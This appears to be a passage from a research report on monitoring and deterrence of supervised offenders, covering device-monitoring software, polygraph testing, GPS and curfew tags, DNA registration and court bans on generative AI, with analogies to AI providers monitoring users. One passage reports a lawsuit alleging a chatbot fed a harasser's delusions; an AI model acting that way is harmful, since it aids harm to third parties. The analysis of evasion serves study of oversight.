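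For the Bedfordshire thesis, the researcher interviewed 47 police officers from 40 forces about the software. Only 17 forces used it, so many of the officers were judging a tool that their own force had never deployed. They saw a range of possible benefits but also significant drawbacks, found the law ambiguous, and wanted guidance on almost every aspect of using the software. The thesis concludes that police lack evidence about how and when to deploy it, and that forces first need to be clearer about what they want it to achieve and how to measure that.

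It is hard to judge the software by the number of breaches it detects, because forces that use it to gather evidence should want many, while forces that use it to change behaviour should want few. The U.S. Probation Office's *Computer and Internet Monitoring Program*, a page for people under supervision in Kansas, lists deterrence, public protection and rehabilitation as the programme's purposes. The programme also lets people use the internet for legitimate purposes, which may help them find work and housing. Monitoring could therefore reduce reoffending even if it deterred no one, because the alternative was a ban on internet use that made ordinary life harder.

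Reviews of the wider field have not settled whether monitoring software reduces reoffending. Christensen, Rayment-McHugh and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding what works in the police management of child sex offenders*, searched five databases and analysed 61 articles from a five-year period. They identified technology-assisted management as one of two key strategies, alongside formal, targeted supervision. But their review covered both what works and what merely "shows promise", so it could include a tool whose effect had not been measured.

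### Why counts of breaches don't settle the question

Smoothwall reports that eSafe provides 20 to 30 evidential statements a month to support prosecutions. If each concerned a different person, that would be 240 to 360 people a year, or about 3% to 5% of the 7,500 under monitoring. The statements cover breaches that officers thought serious enough to take further, some of which police might never have found without the software.

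Like an AI company's count of bans, the figure depends on both deterrence and detection, so it can't be used to measure either one alone. The true number of breaches is also higher than the recorded number, because the software cannot monitor a device that the offender has hidden. Lancashire Police's *Burnley man jailed for breaching Sexual Harm Prevention Order* (2026) describes a man whose undeclared laptop, which he had been using for a few weeks, was discovered only when officers visited his home.

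When The Sunday Post reported on Scottish police's use of the software, no offender in Scotland had yet faced prosecution because of a tip-off from it, and police took this as a sign that it worked. They may be right, but one would also expect no prosecutions if few people had the software, if offenders used other devices, or if officers dealt with breaches informally. If both this result and the 30 statements a month elsewhere count as success, neither number can test whether the software works.

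There are still good reasons to expect some deterrence. The offender knows about the software and the police know his name, so the chance of being caught on the monitored device may be far above the 30% threshold Tyler cites.

Other factors probably weaken the effect. The software raises the risk of being caught only on the devices it covers, so an offender may buy a second phone instead of stopping. If officers let minor breaches pass without comment, he may also conclude that nobody is reading the alerts. Some people who seek out abuse images may do so compulsively, and without treatment the threat of being caught may do little to stop them.

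### The comparison that would answer it

Comparing reoffending among people with and without the software would be misleading, because officers choose who gets it. Dorset Police say they allow devices only to offenders they have individually assessed as safe to manage. The software therefore goes to people the police already consider manageable, some of whom volunteered for it, and they would probably reoffend less than average even if it did nothing. Officers elsewhere might choose the people who worry them most, which would make the software look less effective than it is.

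Random assignment would solve this problem. Officers would list the people eligible for the software, and a computer would assign half of them to receive it while the rest had ordinary supervision. If 10% of the comparison group committed a new offence within a year and the software cut this to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the software halved reoffending to 5%, about 430 in each group would be enough. More than 7,500 people are under monitoring in the UK, so even the larger trial is possible, but no single force could run it.

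Researchers would also need a measure of offending that did not depend on the software. After a year, specialists could examine every device in both groups, without notice, for illegal material and deleted files. Offences discovered through victims or reports from online platforms would help to cover undeclared devices.

Even a clear fall in offending could come from officers catching people early and returning them to prison or getting them into treatment, rather than from deterrence. Deterrence should start on the day the software is installed, before any officer has responded to an alert. Researchers could compare the two groups' conduct up to the first official response, using the dates of files on their devices.

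If a trial proved impossible, the next best option would be to compare forces that adopted the software at different times. Researchers could check whether reoffending fell in each force after adoption, relative to forces that had not yet adopted it. This would be weaker evidence than a trial, because forces that adopted early may also have been improving their supervision in other ways.

Researchers have already made similar comparisons for electronic tags. A Ministry of Justice evaluation compared people on tagged curfews with a matched control group who had no tag. A study sponsored by the National Institute of Justice followed 516 high-risk people on parole in California for a year, half of them wearing GPS devices.

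### Orders that restrict the use of AI

Judges have begun to restrict the use of generative AI in the same orders. In February 2024 a court in England made a sexual harm prevention order against Anthony Dover, who had made more than 1,000 indecent images of children. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Sex offender banned from using generative AI*, he may not "use, visit or access" AI tools that create content without specific permission. The ban lasts five years, covers text as well as images, and explicitly includes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Press reports did not make clear whether he had used AI in his offences. heise online's *UK: Sex offender banned from using AI tools for five years* called it the first known case of its kind.

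Courts in later cases have not always needed to ban AI by name. In December 2025 a court in Lewes gave James Castell a suspended prison sentence and a ten-year order that tightly controls his use of digital devices in general. Sussex Police presented the case as an example of criminals using AI. In the United States, the sample wording in the U.S. Courts' *Restrictions on Viewing Sexually Explicit Materials* covers computer-generated pictures, so a judge can forbid the images without mentioning the tool that made them.

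Bans like Dover's are hard to enforce without access to the offender's devices. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so no provider sees the prompts of someone who runs it at home. The police might learn of a breach from monitoring software, as they did with Evans, or from searching the computer. A hosted service could refuse the offender, but only if it knew about the ban.

In one California case, a judge gave the order to the provider rather than the user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and was made in a civil case, not as part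 of a criminal sentence. It covered only the account that OpenAI already knew about, whereas monitoring software on the man's phone could have recorded him opening another.

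## How often do monitored people evade supervision?

Evading supervision means acting where the monitor cannot see, for example on a phone that an offender never told the police about. Other breaches are visible to the monitor, as when a man on a tagged curfew comes home an hour late and his tag records it. Official statistics on breaches mix the two, and they leave out any evasion that nobody discovers.

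The breaches that officers detect, the evasion that offenders admit, and the evasion that actually occurs are three different quantities. Suppose 40 of 100 supervised men use an undeclared phone during a year. Officers find 10 of the phones, and another 12 men admit to having one when questioned. The breach rate is 10%, detected and admitted evasion together come to 22%, and the true rate is 40%. Like an AI company's count of bans, the breach rate can rise because supervision has improved. If officers make more surprise visits the next year and find 18 phones, the breach rate rises to 18%, even if fewer men are hiding one.

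### Breaches that officers record

Much of the data comes from electronic tags, which courts and prisons use more every year. Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice* (2026) reports that 27,847 people were under electronic monitoring in June 2026, over 2,300 more than a year earlier. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring*, a research review, puts breach rates at "often around 30 per cent". Breaches tend to come early in an order and are less common when the curfew is shorter than the maximum. Many people who breach still finish their orders, and around 80% of orders are completed. Much of the breaching looks like people struggling to fit their lives around a curfew, with little attempt to hide anything.

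The rate also depends heavily on what one counts. Galisteo, Hillier and colleagues (2019), in *Process evaluation of the Global Positioning System (GPS) Electronic Monitoring Pilot*, analysed a trial of location tags in two English regions between October 2016 and March 2018. Of the 570 people who wore a tag, 80% had at least one recorded violation, meaning an alert that might call for action. But 43% of the 3,390 violations were flat batteries, and another 25% were curfew lapses too short to count against the wearer. The monitoring centre passed about three-quarters of all violations to the officers responsible, who dealt with most of them by phone call or verbal advice and took enforcement action over 12%. The authorities removed 31% of the tags early because of a breach or other bad conduct. The trial's "breach rate" could therefore be given as 80% or 31%. Prisoners released early on a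 home curfew had the most violations per day of any large group but were the least likely to have the tag removed for bad conduct.

A wearer may let a monitoring device's battery go flat by accident or on purpose. Either way, staff at the monitoring centre can see that they have lost track of him and can call him. Software on a declared laptop doesn't alert anyone when its user switches to an undeclared one.

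Official figures on breaches of sexual harm prevention orders are incomplete. Courts in England and Wales imposed 7,221 of these orders in 2024/25, and 78 offenders went to prison for breaching one or its older equivalent, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA) Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). Those 78 were about 6% of the sexual offenders whom several agencies manage together through formal meetings, up from 2% the year before. The ministry does not collect this figure for offenders at the ordinary level of management, which covers 99% of everyone under these arrangements. It also does not separate breaches involving devices, such as hiding a phone, from other breaches, such as a forbidden visit to a playground.

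Registered sexual offenders must also keep the police informed of certain personal details, and failing to do so is a crime. About 2,422 people received a caution or conviction for this in 2024/25, equal to about 3% of the 73,047 on the register. Among offenders managed jointly by several agencies, the figure was 9%. These offenders probably pose more risk, but officers also watch them more closely, and the figures can't separate the two effects. The overall total for 2021–22 was 1,905, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences*. The 27% rise since then could reflect more people on the register, more checks or worse behaviour.

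The Scottish Government reports that police charged 6% of registered sex offenders with a breach in 2024–25, and the rate has stayed around 5% to 6% in most recent years. Scotland's higher rate does not necessarily mean that its offenders evade supervision more than England's, because the Scottish figure counts charges while the English one counts cautions and convictions. The Scottish Government also says that police enforce the rules robustly to find breaches early.

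There seems to be no published count of Americans who lose their supervised release over an undisclosed device. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Browder* (2017) shows how hard such a count would be to interpret. Brian Browder, who had served a sentence for possessing child abuse images, brought a laptop to his probation officer in March 2016 so that she could have monitoring software installed. He objected when he saw how much the software would record, partly because he was using a computer to prepare a legal challenge to his own case. He refused to leave the laptop or say what he would do with it. Officers searched his home and found flash drives and memory cards but no computer, and he would not tell them where it was.

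The trial judge found that Browder had violated the monitoring condition, sentenced him to the time he had already spent in detention, and returned him to the same supervision. The appeals court upheld the finding. A count of violations would group his case with those of people who had secretly used a second phone for months, even though Browder had shown his officer the laptop and openly refused to comply. The ruling doesn't indicate that anyone learned whether he kept using it.

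### What offenders admit under a polygraph

Supervisors can also ask offenders directly, and some jurisdictions add a polygraph, or lie detector, because offenders have reasons to lie. The machine records breathing, heart activity and sweating while the offender answers yes-or-no questions, on the theory that lying causes measurable arousal. An examiner can ask about conduct anywhere, including on undeclared devices that monitoring software does not cover. According to the US Courts' *Polygraph for Sex Offender Management*, federal officers may respond to a result with closer supervision or a separate investigation, but a result cannot be the only reason for revoking supervision.

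*An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2014) provides the best British evidence. From April 2009, people leaving prison after a sentence of a year or more for a sexual offence had to take polygraph tests if they lived in one of eight probation areas in the Midlands. The researchers compared 332 of them with 303 similar offenders under ordinary supervision in seven northern areas. Every three months for 21 months, they phoned each offender's probation officer and asked what the offender had disclosed. They counted only disclosures that the officer thought relevant to the person's risk, treatment or supervision.

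Of the tested offenders, 76.5% made at least one such disclosure, compared with 51.2% of the untested. The tested group averaged 2.60 disclosures each and the untested group 1.25. The most common disclosures concerned changes of circumstance or risky behaviour, such as more access to children or contact with other sexual offenders. Nearly two-thirds of the disclosures in the polygraph sessions came in the interview before the test, so the prospect of the test seems to have prompted more disclosure than the test itself. In ordinary appointments, the two groups disclosed about the same amount.

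Neither percentage is an evasion rate, because relevant disclosures could include abusive fantasies or old offences as well as current rule-breaking. An offender who volunteers that he has moved in with a family is also cooperating with supervision. The 25-point gap is more informative because it suggests how much stays hidden when officers rely on ordinary conversation.

The comparison was not randomized. The tested men had spent longer in the community, 343 days on average against 272, though the gap in the number of disclosures remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Tested offenders also had an extra interview that the others did not, and some might have talked just as freely in it without the polygraph. An earlier voluntary trial found that the odds of a relevant disclosure were 14 times higher with the polygraph, but Gannon and colleagues put the figure at about three and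 attribute the difference to flaws in the earlier study. Tested offenders disclosed more, but officers rated their disclosures as no more serious than those of the untested group.

The trial also shows how better detection can raise the number of recorded breaches. Probation sent 70 of the tested offenders (21%) back to prison, compared with 42 of the untested (14%). Officers attributed 22 of the tested group's recalls to the polygraph. Without those, the group's recall rate would also be 14%. Someone who saw only the recall figures might conclude that testing had made offenders behave worse.

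How many were still lying? On the first test, 50.6% passed and 28.6% failed, while the rest mostly gave unclear results. Among those with a clear result, then, about 36% failed. The Independent quotes the Ministry of Justice as saying that the tests are about 90% accurate, but notes that the research behind the figure came from the American Polygraph Association, whose members include polygraph examiners. If the test is right 90% of the time about liars and truth-tellers alike, the share of liars, *t*, must satisfy

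0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) = 0.36

which gives a *t* of about 33%. If the test is right only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives about 15%, because the machine would fail 30% of people even if everyone told the truth. The estimate of hidden rule-breaking more than halves, and nothing about the offenders has changed. It also leaves out anyone who confessed in the interview and then passed.

Fewer people failed on later tests. Gannon and colleagues suggest that offenders may have begun to comply, but also consider whether some learned to beat the test. They think this is less likely because unclear and invalid results did not become more common. However, someone who beat the test would pass, which would not add to those results.

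A smaller British study from 2004 has a similar ambiguity. Researchers told some of 50 volunteers to expect a polygraph in three months and told the others to expect a "behaviour review". The warning made no significant difference, and 78% of those tested failed. Everyone then knew that another test was coming in six months, and 71% passed it. But only 21 of the original 50 took the second test, so the pass rate may have risen because men with more to hide dropped out.

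Critics also doubt that admissions lead to less offending. Elvin, Little and colleagues (2021), in *Why polygraph testing does not consistently lead to reduced recidivism*, found nine studies of polygraphs and reoffending, all from North America. They accept that testing brings out more disclosures, but found no convincing evidence that it reduces sexual reoffending. In one of the better studies, researchers followed matched groups for five years. Supervisors seemed not to have known about 60% to 80% of the risky behaviour that the tested men revealed. Sexual reoffending did not differ between the groups, but violent reoffending was lower among the tested men, at 2.9% against 11.5%.

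Elvin and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Tests may damage trust between an offender and the people treating him, and supervisors may not act on what they learn. Testing might also deter some offences while uncovering others that would have stayed hidden, so the recorded rate barely changes. A person who lies and passes may also conclude that he can get away with offending.

Official records can miss much of what people later admit. Bourke et al. (2014) studied 127 American suspects in child abuse image cases who had no known history of abusing a child in person. At first 4.7% admitted to having done so, and another 52.8% disclosed it during polygraph procedures. These men were under investigation, not supervision, and the figures concern past abuse, so they don't measure how often monitored people evade supervision.

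### Devices that police never learn of

The number of undeclared devices found, such as the Burnley man's laptop, depends partly on how hard anyone looks for them. Police inspectors reviewed two rounds of inspections in England and Wales for *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse* (2026) and found that some forces were poorly equipped to look.

National guidance tells officers to visit registered sex offenders without notice and in pairs. Inspectors found that some forces announced their visits, and that in others officers usually went alone. Many forces had large backlogs of visits. In one force, officers without any digital training examined offenders' devices by hand and relied on each other for advice. Another force had no technology to help officers review computers and phones, and its officers weren't confident that they could recognise a breach. The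 inspectors also found offenders who were still under court orders in "reactive management", in which police respond to new intelligence instead of checking regularly.

A force like this would record few breaches, so its offenders might look unusually well behaved. The inspectors warn that reoffending can also go undetected when officers miss visits, but they don't estimate how much, which would be hard to do. The most direct method would be to choose offenders at random and search their homes without notice. If officers searched 200 homes and found an undeclared device in 20, they could estimate that more than 10% of offenders have one, since a search can miss a phone kept at work or at a friend's house.

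### How evasion lowers the chance of detection

Even a rough idea of how much misuse has moved out of sight changes what a monitor's accuracy means. Let *d*₁ be the share of misuse that the monitor catches on the devices or accounts it covers, and *d*₂ the share of all other misuse that comes to light in some way, perhaps through a victim or a home visit. If a share *e* of all misuse happens out of the monitor's sight, the overall chance of detection is

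*D* = (1 − *e*) × *d*₁ + *e* × *d*₂

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of the misuse it can see, and only 2% of other misuse is detected. If 30% of misuse moves out of the monitor's view, the overall detection rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2% = 42.6%. If all of it moves, the rate is 2%, however good the monitor is. The table also includes a monitor that catches 90% of the misuse it can see.

| Share of misuse out of sight | Monitor catches 60% in its sight | Monitor catches 90% in its sight |
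|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 30% | 42.6% | 63.6% |
| 60% | 25.2% | 37.2% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Replacing the weaker monitor with the stronger one helps only if enough misuse stays within its coverage. Suppose the upgrade scares users into evading it, and the share of misuse outside its coverage doubles from 30% to 60%. Overall detection then falls from 42.6% to 37.2%, even though the new monitor's detection rate on the misuse it covers is about 50% higher. An owner who judged the monitor by its accuracy on the accounts it covers would think the upgrade had worked.

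Someone who stays in view has a 60% chance of detection for each misuse, and someone who moves out of view has a 2% chance, so no individual faces the 42.6% average. Only the 60% is above the threshold of about 30% that Tyler cites for deterrence to work. The monitor may therefore deter people who don't think of evading it, or don't bother to, but have little effect on the rest.

The average rate of evasion is a poor guide to how much misuse a monitor detects, because the people who evade are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 100 users misuse a service. Ninety do so once a month and hide nothing, and ten do so 20 times a month and hide everything. If everyone answered honestly, a survey would find that 10% of users evade the monitor. Using 10% as *e* in the formula gives a detection rate of about 54%. But the ten evaders commit 200 of the 290 acts of misuse, so the true value of *e* is 69%.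 The monitor detects 54 of the casual users' acts and only 4 of the evaders', which is 58 out of 290, or 20%.

The gap widens if determined people also do more harm with each act. In the polygraph trial, higher-risk offenders failed the first test more often than low-risk ones, which fits the idea that the people who most need monitoring hide the most. This is weak evidence, because people can fail a polygraph without lying. But even a low average rate of evasion would not be reassuring if most of the dangerous people were among the evaders.

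For the determined group, only raising *d*₂ makes detection more likely. If it rose from 2% to 10%, the overall detection rate in the first example would increase only from 42.6% to 45%, but each hidden act would be five times as likely to be detected. Under court supervision, officers can raise *d*₂ through surprise visits, searches, and questions about conduct away from the monitored device. An AI provider can't visit users, but it can look for links between accounts. It may miss those links, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

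## Are known offenders deterred when they become easier to catch?

Known offenders usually commit fewer crimes once they become easier to catch. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where police began storing the DNA of far more of the people they charged. Storing their DNA reduced reoffending within a year by about 40%. The evidence on electronic tags is more mixed, and publishing sex offender registers may do harm.

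DNA registration is a cleaner test of deterrence than monitoring software because it is much harder to evade. An offender can't change his DNA, but he can avoid the software by using a phone that his supervising officer doesn't know about.

### Denmark's DNA database

When Denmark set up its DNA database in 2000, police could register only suspects in the most serious crimes, and only if the profile was essential to a particular investigation. A reform in May 2005 let them register anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, which included burglary and simple assault. Officers could also take the sample themselves instead of calling in medical staff. Many officers were on holiday over the summer and stations were slow to stock the sampling kits, but by October almost 40% of the people charged entered the database, up from 4% in May.

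Anker and colleagues studied 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 whom police had charged in the two years before the reform or the two years after it, excluding the summer of 2005. They compared everyone charged before the reform with everyone charged after it, whether or not police had registered them, and found a drop in reoffending of roughly 2.3 percentage points. Because the reform added only about 35% of the men charged to the database, this means a drop of about 6.5 points among the men it added.

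Of the men charged before the reform, 15.3% committed another crime within a year that led to a conviction, so a drop of 6.5 points is a 42% reduction. The drop was 7.5 points after two years, from a base of 29.8%, and 4.7 points after three years, from a base of 37.5%. The three-year result was only marginally significant. The weakening of the effect is probably partly an artefact, since men in the comparison group who reoffended later were increasingly likely to enter the database themselves. Some registered men may also have learned that DNA evidence was less powerful than television crime shows had led them to believe.

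Several checks support the result. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years. The men charged after the reform included slightly fewer thieves and slightly more violent offenders, but their backgrounds predicted the same rate of reoffending. Compared with the spring before the reform, crimes reported to the police also fell by about 5%, and reported burglaries by 5% to 10%. A national before-and-after comparison is weak evidence on its own, but better detection can't explain this fall, because victims report burglaries whether or not anyone catches the burglar.

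To separate deterrence from detection, Anker and colleagues compared charges brought within three weeks of the crime, too soon for a DNA match, with later charges. In the first year, registration cut the probability of a conviction after an early charge by 5.7 percentage points, or 43%. Convictions after later charges hardly changed, which suggests that extra DNA matches offset the fall in crime.

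The size of each effect follows from the three-year figures. Without registration, each man would have committed an estimated 1.63 crimes, of which police would have solved about 40%. These figures exclude offences such as bicycle theft that police almost never solve. About 62% of solved crimes led to a charge within three weeks. Registration reduced convictions after these fast charges by about 0.13 per man. If it had only deterred crime, convictions after slower charges would have fallen in proportion, by about 0.08 per man. They did not fall, so the database must have helped police solve about 0.08 more crimes per man.

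Since police solve only about a quarter of all these crimes within three weeks, 0.13 fewer fast convictions means about 0.52 fewer crimes per man, a fall of 32%. The extra crimes solved raised the chance of being caught from about 40% to 45%, an increase of 12%. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another, so

elasticity of crime with respect to detection = −32% ÷ 12% ≈ −2.7

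A 1% increase in the chance of being caught reduces crime by about 2.7%, an elasticity of about −2.7. This calculation divides the extra crimes solved by the 1.63 crimes each man would have committed without registration. Dividing them by the 1.11 crimes he did commit gives a 17% increase in the chance of being caught and an elasticity nearer −1.8.

Either number means offending falls faster than detection rises, so police record fewer offences even though they solve a larger share. In the earlier scam detector example, detection tripled and attempts fell by only 30%, so the provider recorded more scams. If scammers had responded as strongly as these Danish men, the provider's count would have dropped.

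The exact elasticity is uncertain. The method assumes that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes equally. If the two effects differed by 20%, the elasticity would lie between about −2.4 and −2.9. The method also assumes that the men judged the risk correctly. If they thought the database had doubled their chance of being caught, when it had raised it by an eighth, the same fall in crime would imply a much weaker response to perceived risk. Their risk of being caught was also already about 40%, above the 30% that Tyler cites as a threshold for deterrence, so the Danish result is weak evidence of what happens when detection rises from 2% to 5%.

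Registration reduced reoffending by a larger proportion among beginners. Among men facing their first charge, 7% would normally have reoffended within a year, and registration cut that by 4.8 points, or 71%. Among men with earlier charges, it cut a rate of 23% by 6.8 points, or 30%. It therefore prevented at least as much reoffending per person in the experienced group, though far more remained. Registered men aged 24 to 30 also worked about four more months over the next four years, and younger ones spent more time in education. Registration didn't seem to damage their lives, perhaps because only the police could see the database.

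### GPS tags for thieves and robbers

In April 2021 the British government began putting GPS tags on people leaving prison after sentences of a year or more for theft, burglary or robbery. The scheme started in six police areas of England and Wales and reached 19 that September. Eligible people had to join, and wore the tag for up to a year. Police sent details of new burglaries, robberies and certain thefts to a central team, which checked whether anyone wearing a tag had been within 100 metres of the crime around the time it happened.

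Sinclair and McAlonan (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*, compared 500 tagged men with 1,208 similar men who had left prison to live in areas without the scheme. They matched the men by propensity score, an estimate from each man's record of how likely someone like him was to be in the tagged group. Within a year, 26.2% of the tagged men had committed a proven reoffence, compared with 33.2% of the others. The tagged men averaged 0.69 reoffences each, a third fewer than the average of 1.04 among the others.

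This design has an advantage over most studies of supervision because whether a man wore a tag depended on where he went to live, not on what an officer thought of him. However, the analysts left out tagged men whose monitoring began more than two weeks after release, often because they had no fixed address. Homeless men may well reoffend more than others. If the comparison group still included some of them, the tag would look more effective than it was.

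The location checks produced few convictions. By the end of 2024 police had submitted 1.2 million crimes for checking, and the central team had sent back 31,963 alerts about tagged people near a crime. Those alerts led to 237 charges or summonses and 163 convictions, including those of people with shorter sentences who joined the scheme later. Some of these cases did not involve a tagged person, because police forces had recorded them wrongly. Police seem to have found the data more useful for ruling suspects out. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate, very roughly, that it avoided 16,000 arrests.

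The tagged men may have reoffended less because they overestimated their chance of being caught. A man who knows that a satellite is tracking him may assume that the police check every burglary against his movements and that a match will convict him. He would be more or less right about the checking, but a match usually doesn't lead to a conviction. If so, most of the fall in reoffending was due to the risk the men perceived.

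But the small number of convictions doesn't prove that the real risk of being caught was low. Although only 0.5% of alerts led to a conviction, most alerts probably concerned people who happened to live near a crime or walk past it. The evaluation doesn't give the chance that a tagged burglar would be caught for a burglary. If that chance was high and most tagged men stopped because of it, there would also have been few convictions.

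The kinds of crime the men went on to commit partly test whether they feared the location check. If they did, the crimes it covered should have fallen most. Robbery made up 4% of reoffences in the comparison group and only 1% in the tagged group, which is consistent with that. Theft made up 39% in both groups, so it fell only as much as reoffending overall. But this is not strong evidence against the idea, because the theft category is broader than the list of crimes the team checked.

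The tag had no measurable effect on how well people followed the other rules of their supervision. About 62% of each group went back to prison within a year for breaking their licence conditions, and both groups received about the same number of formal warnings. Since the recall rates were equal, time in prison probably doesn't explain why the tagged men offended less. Probation staff spent an estimated 140,000 hours on the scheme over three years, mostly looking at location data, and their conversations with the men may have contributed to the lower offending. Sinclair and McAlonan could not separate the effects of the tag, the crime checks and this closer supervision.

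### Curfew tags, during and after the sentence

A curfew tag shows only whether its wearer is at home. *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* (Brunton-Smith, 2025) uses court and probation records from England and Wales to compare people sentenced to a tagged curfew between 2014 and 2018 with similar people who had no tag. Some were serving community orders, and others had suspended sentences, under which they would go to prison only if they broke the terms. The table shows the percentage of people convicted of a new offence committed in each period. The first period is the typical time a tag stayed on.

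| Sentence and period | Tagged curfew | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Community order, first 83 days | 17% | 22% |
| Community order, whole order | 24% | 31% |
| Community order, year after it ended | 39% | 38% |
| Suspended sentence, first 140 days | 15% | 18% |
| Suspended sentence, whole order | 24% | 27% |
| Suspended sentence, year after it ended | 30% | 33% |

Tagged people on community orders offended less than untagged people while they wore the tag and for the rest of the order, but the difference disappeared in the following year. Deterrence theory predicts this, because the chance of being caught returns to normal once monitoring ends. Brunton-Smith adds that more of the untagged group had reoffended during the order, so more of them may have spent the following year in prison, unable to offend, which would make that group look better than it should. Among people with suspended sentences,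 a gap of about three points remained after the order ended.

People on tagged curfews also followed other rules better, unlike the thieves and robbers with GPS tags. Among people on community orders, 7% of the tagged group were convicted of breaching their sentence, compared with 16% of the untagged group. The tagged group completed about 65% of their other requirements, such as unpaid work, compared with 54%, and averaged 0.9 warning letters each, compared with 1.3.

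Brunton-Smith got nearly the same results with three different statistical methods, and the effect vanished when he assigned the label "tagged" to people at random, as it should. However, everyone who wore a tag also had a curfew, so he could not tell which was responsible. Someone who must stay home from seven in the evening has fewer opportunities to rob people, whether or not they fear being caught. The tag may still matter because it makes the curfew enforceable, but some of the effect is probably incapacitation. The largest falls were among people originally sentenced for robbery (12 points) and theft (5 points), which is consistent with both deterrence and incapacitation.

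### Tags on domestic abusers and sex offenders

A more recent British scheme has not reduced recorded violence so far. From August 2023, probation officers in parts of England and Wales could require an electronic tag for anyone leaving prison who was at risk of committing domestic abuse. *Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence* (Foster and Youle, 2026) compared 225 tagged people with 225 matched people who had no tag. Police intelligence records showed at least one incident of domestic violence for 44% of the tagged group and 40% of the untagged group, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

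The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 13, so the study was too small to rule out a benefit like the one Brunton-Smith found for curfew tags on community orders. The comparison was also probably biased against the tag. The untagged group came from eligible people whose officers had decided against a tag, often because they thought it unnecessary, so this group may have been less dangerous in ways their records did not show. Tagged people may also have had more of their violence reported, since staff were watching them more closely. The tagged group had fewer incidents in total, 173 against 195, though more tagged people had at least one.

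The scheme also had problems that would weaken deterrence. One person was tagged nearly three weeks after leaving prison, and one victim learned only towards the end of the supervision period that her abuser had never been tagged. One wearer let his battery run out 11 or 12 times and apparently entered a forbidden area, and received a written warning. About 60% of the probation officers surveyed were not confident that they could get the location data. Only 13 wearers answered a survey. Ten said the tag constantly reminded them of their conditions, but only seven thought it would catch them if they did something wrong. Many forms of abuse, such as threats by phone, also don't show up in location data.

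Tags seem to have worked much better on sex offenders in California. *Monitoring High-Risk Sex Offenders With GPS Technology* (Gies, Gainey and colleagues, 2012) compared 258 parolees who wore GPS tags with 258 matched parolees who did not. Within a year, police had arrested 14% of the tagged group and 26% of the others. At any given time, untagged parolees who had not yet been arrested were more than twice as likely to be arrested as tagged ones, and nearly three times as likely to commit a sex-related breach of parole.

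Arrests among people with tags nearly halved even though better monitoring should have made violations more visible, so actual offending probably fell by at least as much. But the California programme also limited how many parolees each officer supervised, and Gies and colleagues found that larger caseloads were associated with more violations and returns to custody. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from officers having more time for each person. GPS supervision cost $35.96 a day per parolee, $8.51 more than ordinary supervision.

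### What the reviews of tagging found

Jyoti Belur and colleagues pooled the results of 17 studies in a meta-analysis. According to the College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017), electronic tags reduced reoffending slightly overall, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Four studies found a significant fall in crime, two found a significant rise, and the rest found no clear difference.

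The results depended partly on how researchers measured reoffending. The seven studies that counted reconvictions or returns to prison showed a significant reduction, while those that counted arrests or parole violations did not. This difference would make sense if tags prevent some crimes but also expose minor breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. An American study that Sinclair and McAlonan cite found that probationers with GPS tags were 19 percentage points less likely to complete their supervision than those without. It is unclear whether they behaved worse or their officers noticed more breaches.

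Sinclair and McAlonan also report results from the 2020 version of Belur and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covered 18 studies. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher number favours the tag. For sex offenders the ratio was 2.41 (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 3.49). If 20% of untagged sex offenders reoffended, that ratio would mean that about 9% of tagged ones did. For people labelled "high risk", the ratio was 1.03, or almost no effect.

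The evidence doesn't show that tags fail on the most dangerous people. The interval for the high-risk group runs from 0.54 to 2.10, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. Researchers also had no common definition of "high risk" and often relied on probation officers' judgement. In a California study of high-risk sex offenders, the tag worked about equally well at different levels of risk. An AI company that labels some users "high risk" should not expect the label alone to predict how they will respond to monitoring.

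The result for sex offenders is more consistent, but it came from only three studies in the earlier version of the review. These offenders may respond more because tags suit the restrictions placed on them. An officer can draw a zone around a school or playground and receive an alert if the wearer enters it, whereas fraud is harder to tie to particular places.

The main weakness of this literature is that it contains few randomised trials. Brunton-Smith counted 24 studies that reviewers had judged good enough for a meta-analysis, and only four assigned tags at random. The conclusions of those four did not differ noticeably from the others. One, in Switzerland, compared tagging with community service among about 240 people. Reoffending was about 10 percentage points lower in the tagged group, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

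### Telling the police, and telling the neighbours

Since the 1990s, American states have required people convicted of sex offences to register their address and other details with the authorities. States later began to publish these details, first on paper registers that people could ask to see, and then online. Some also sent police officers or letters to warn neighbours. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, found that registration and public notification had quite different effects.

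One study used monthly crime reports from 15 states that had introduced sex offender registration laws at different times. Registration reduced reported sex offences, mainly against people the offender knew, such as friends, acquaintances and neighbours. The number of attacks by strangers did not change, so offenders did not seem to be switching to strangers. This fits the idea that registration raises the chance of being caught. If someone reports an assault by an unidentified neighbour, police can start with the registered offenders who live nearby.

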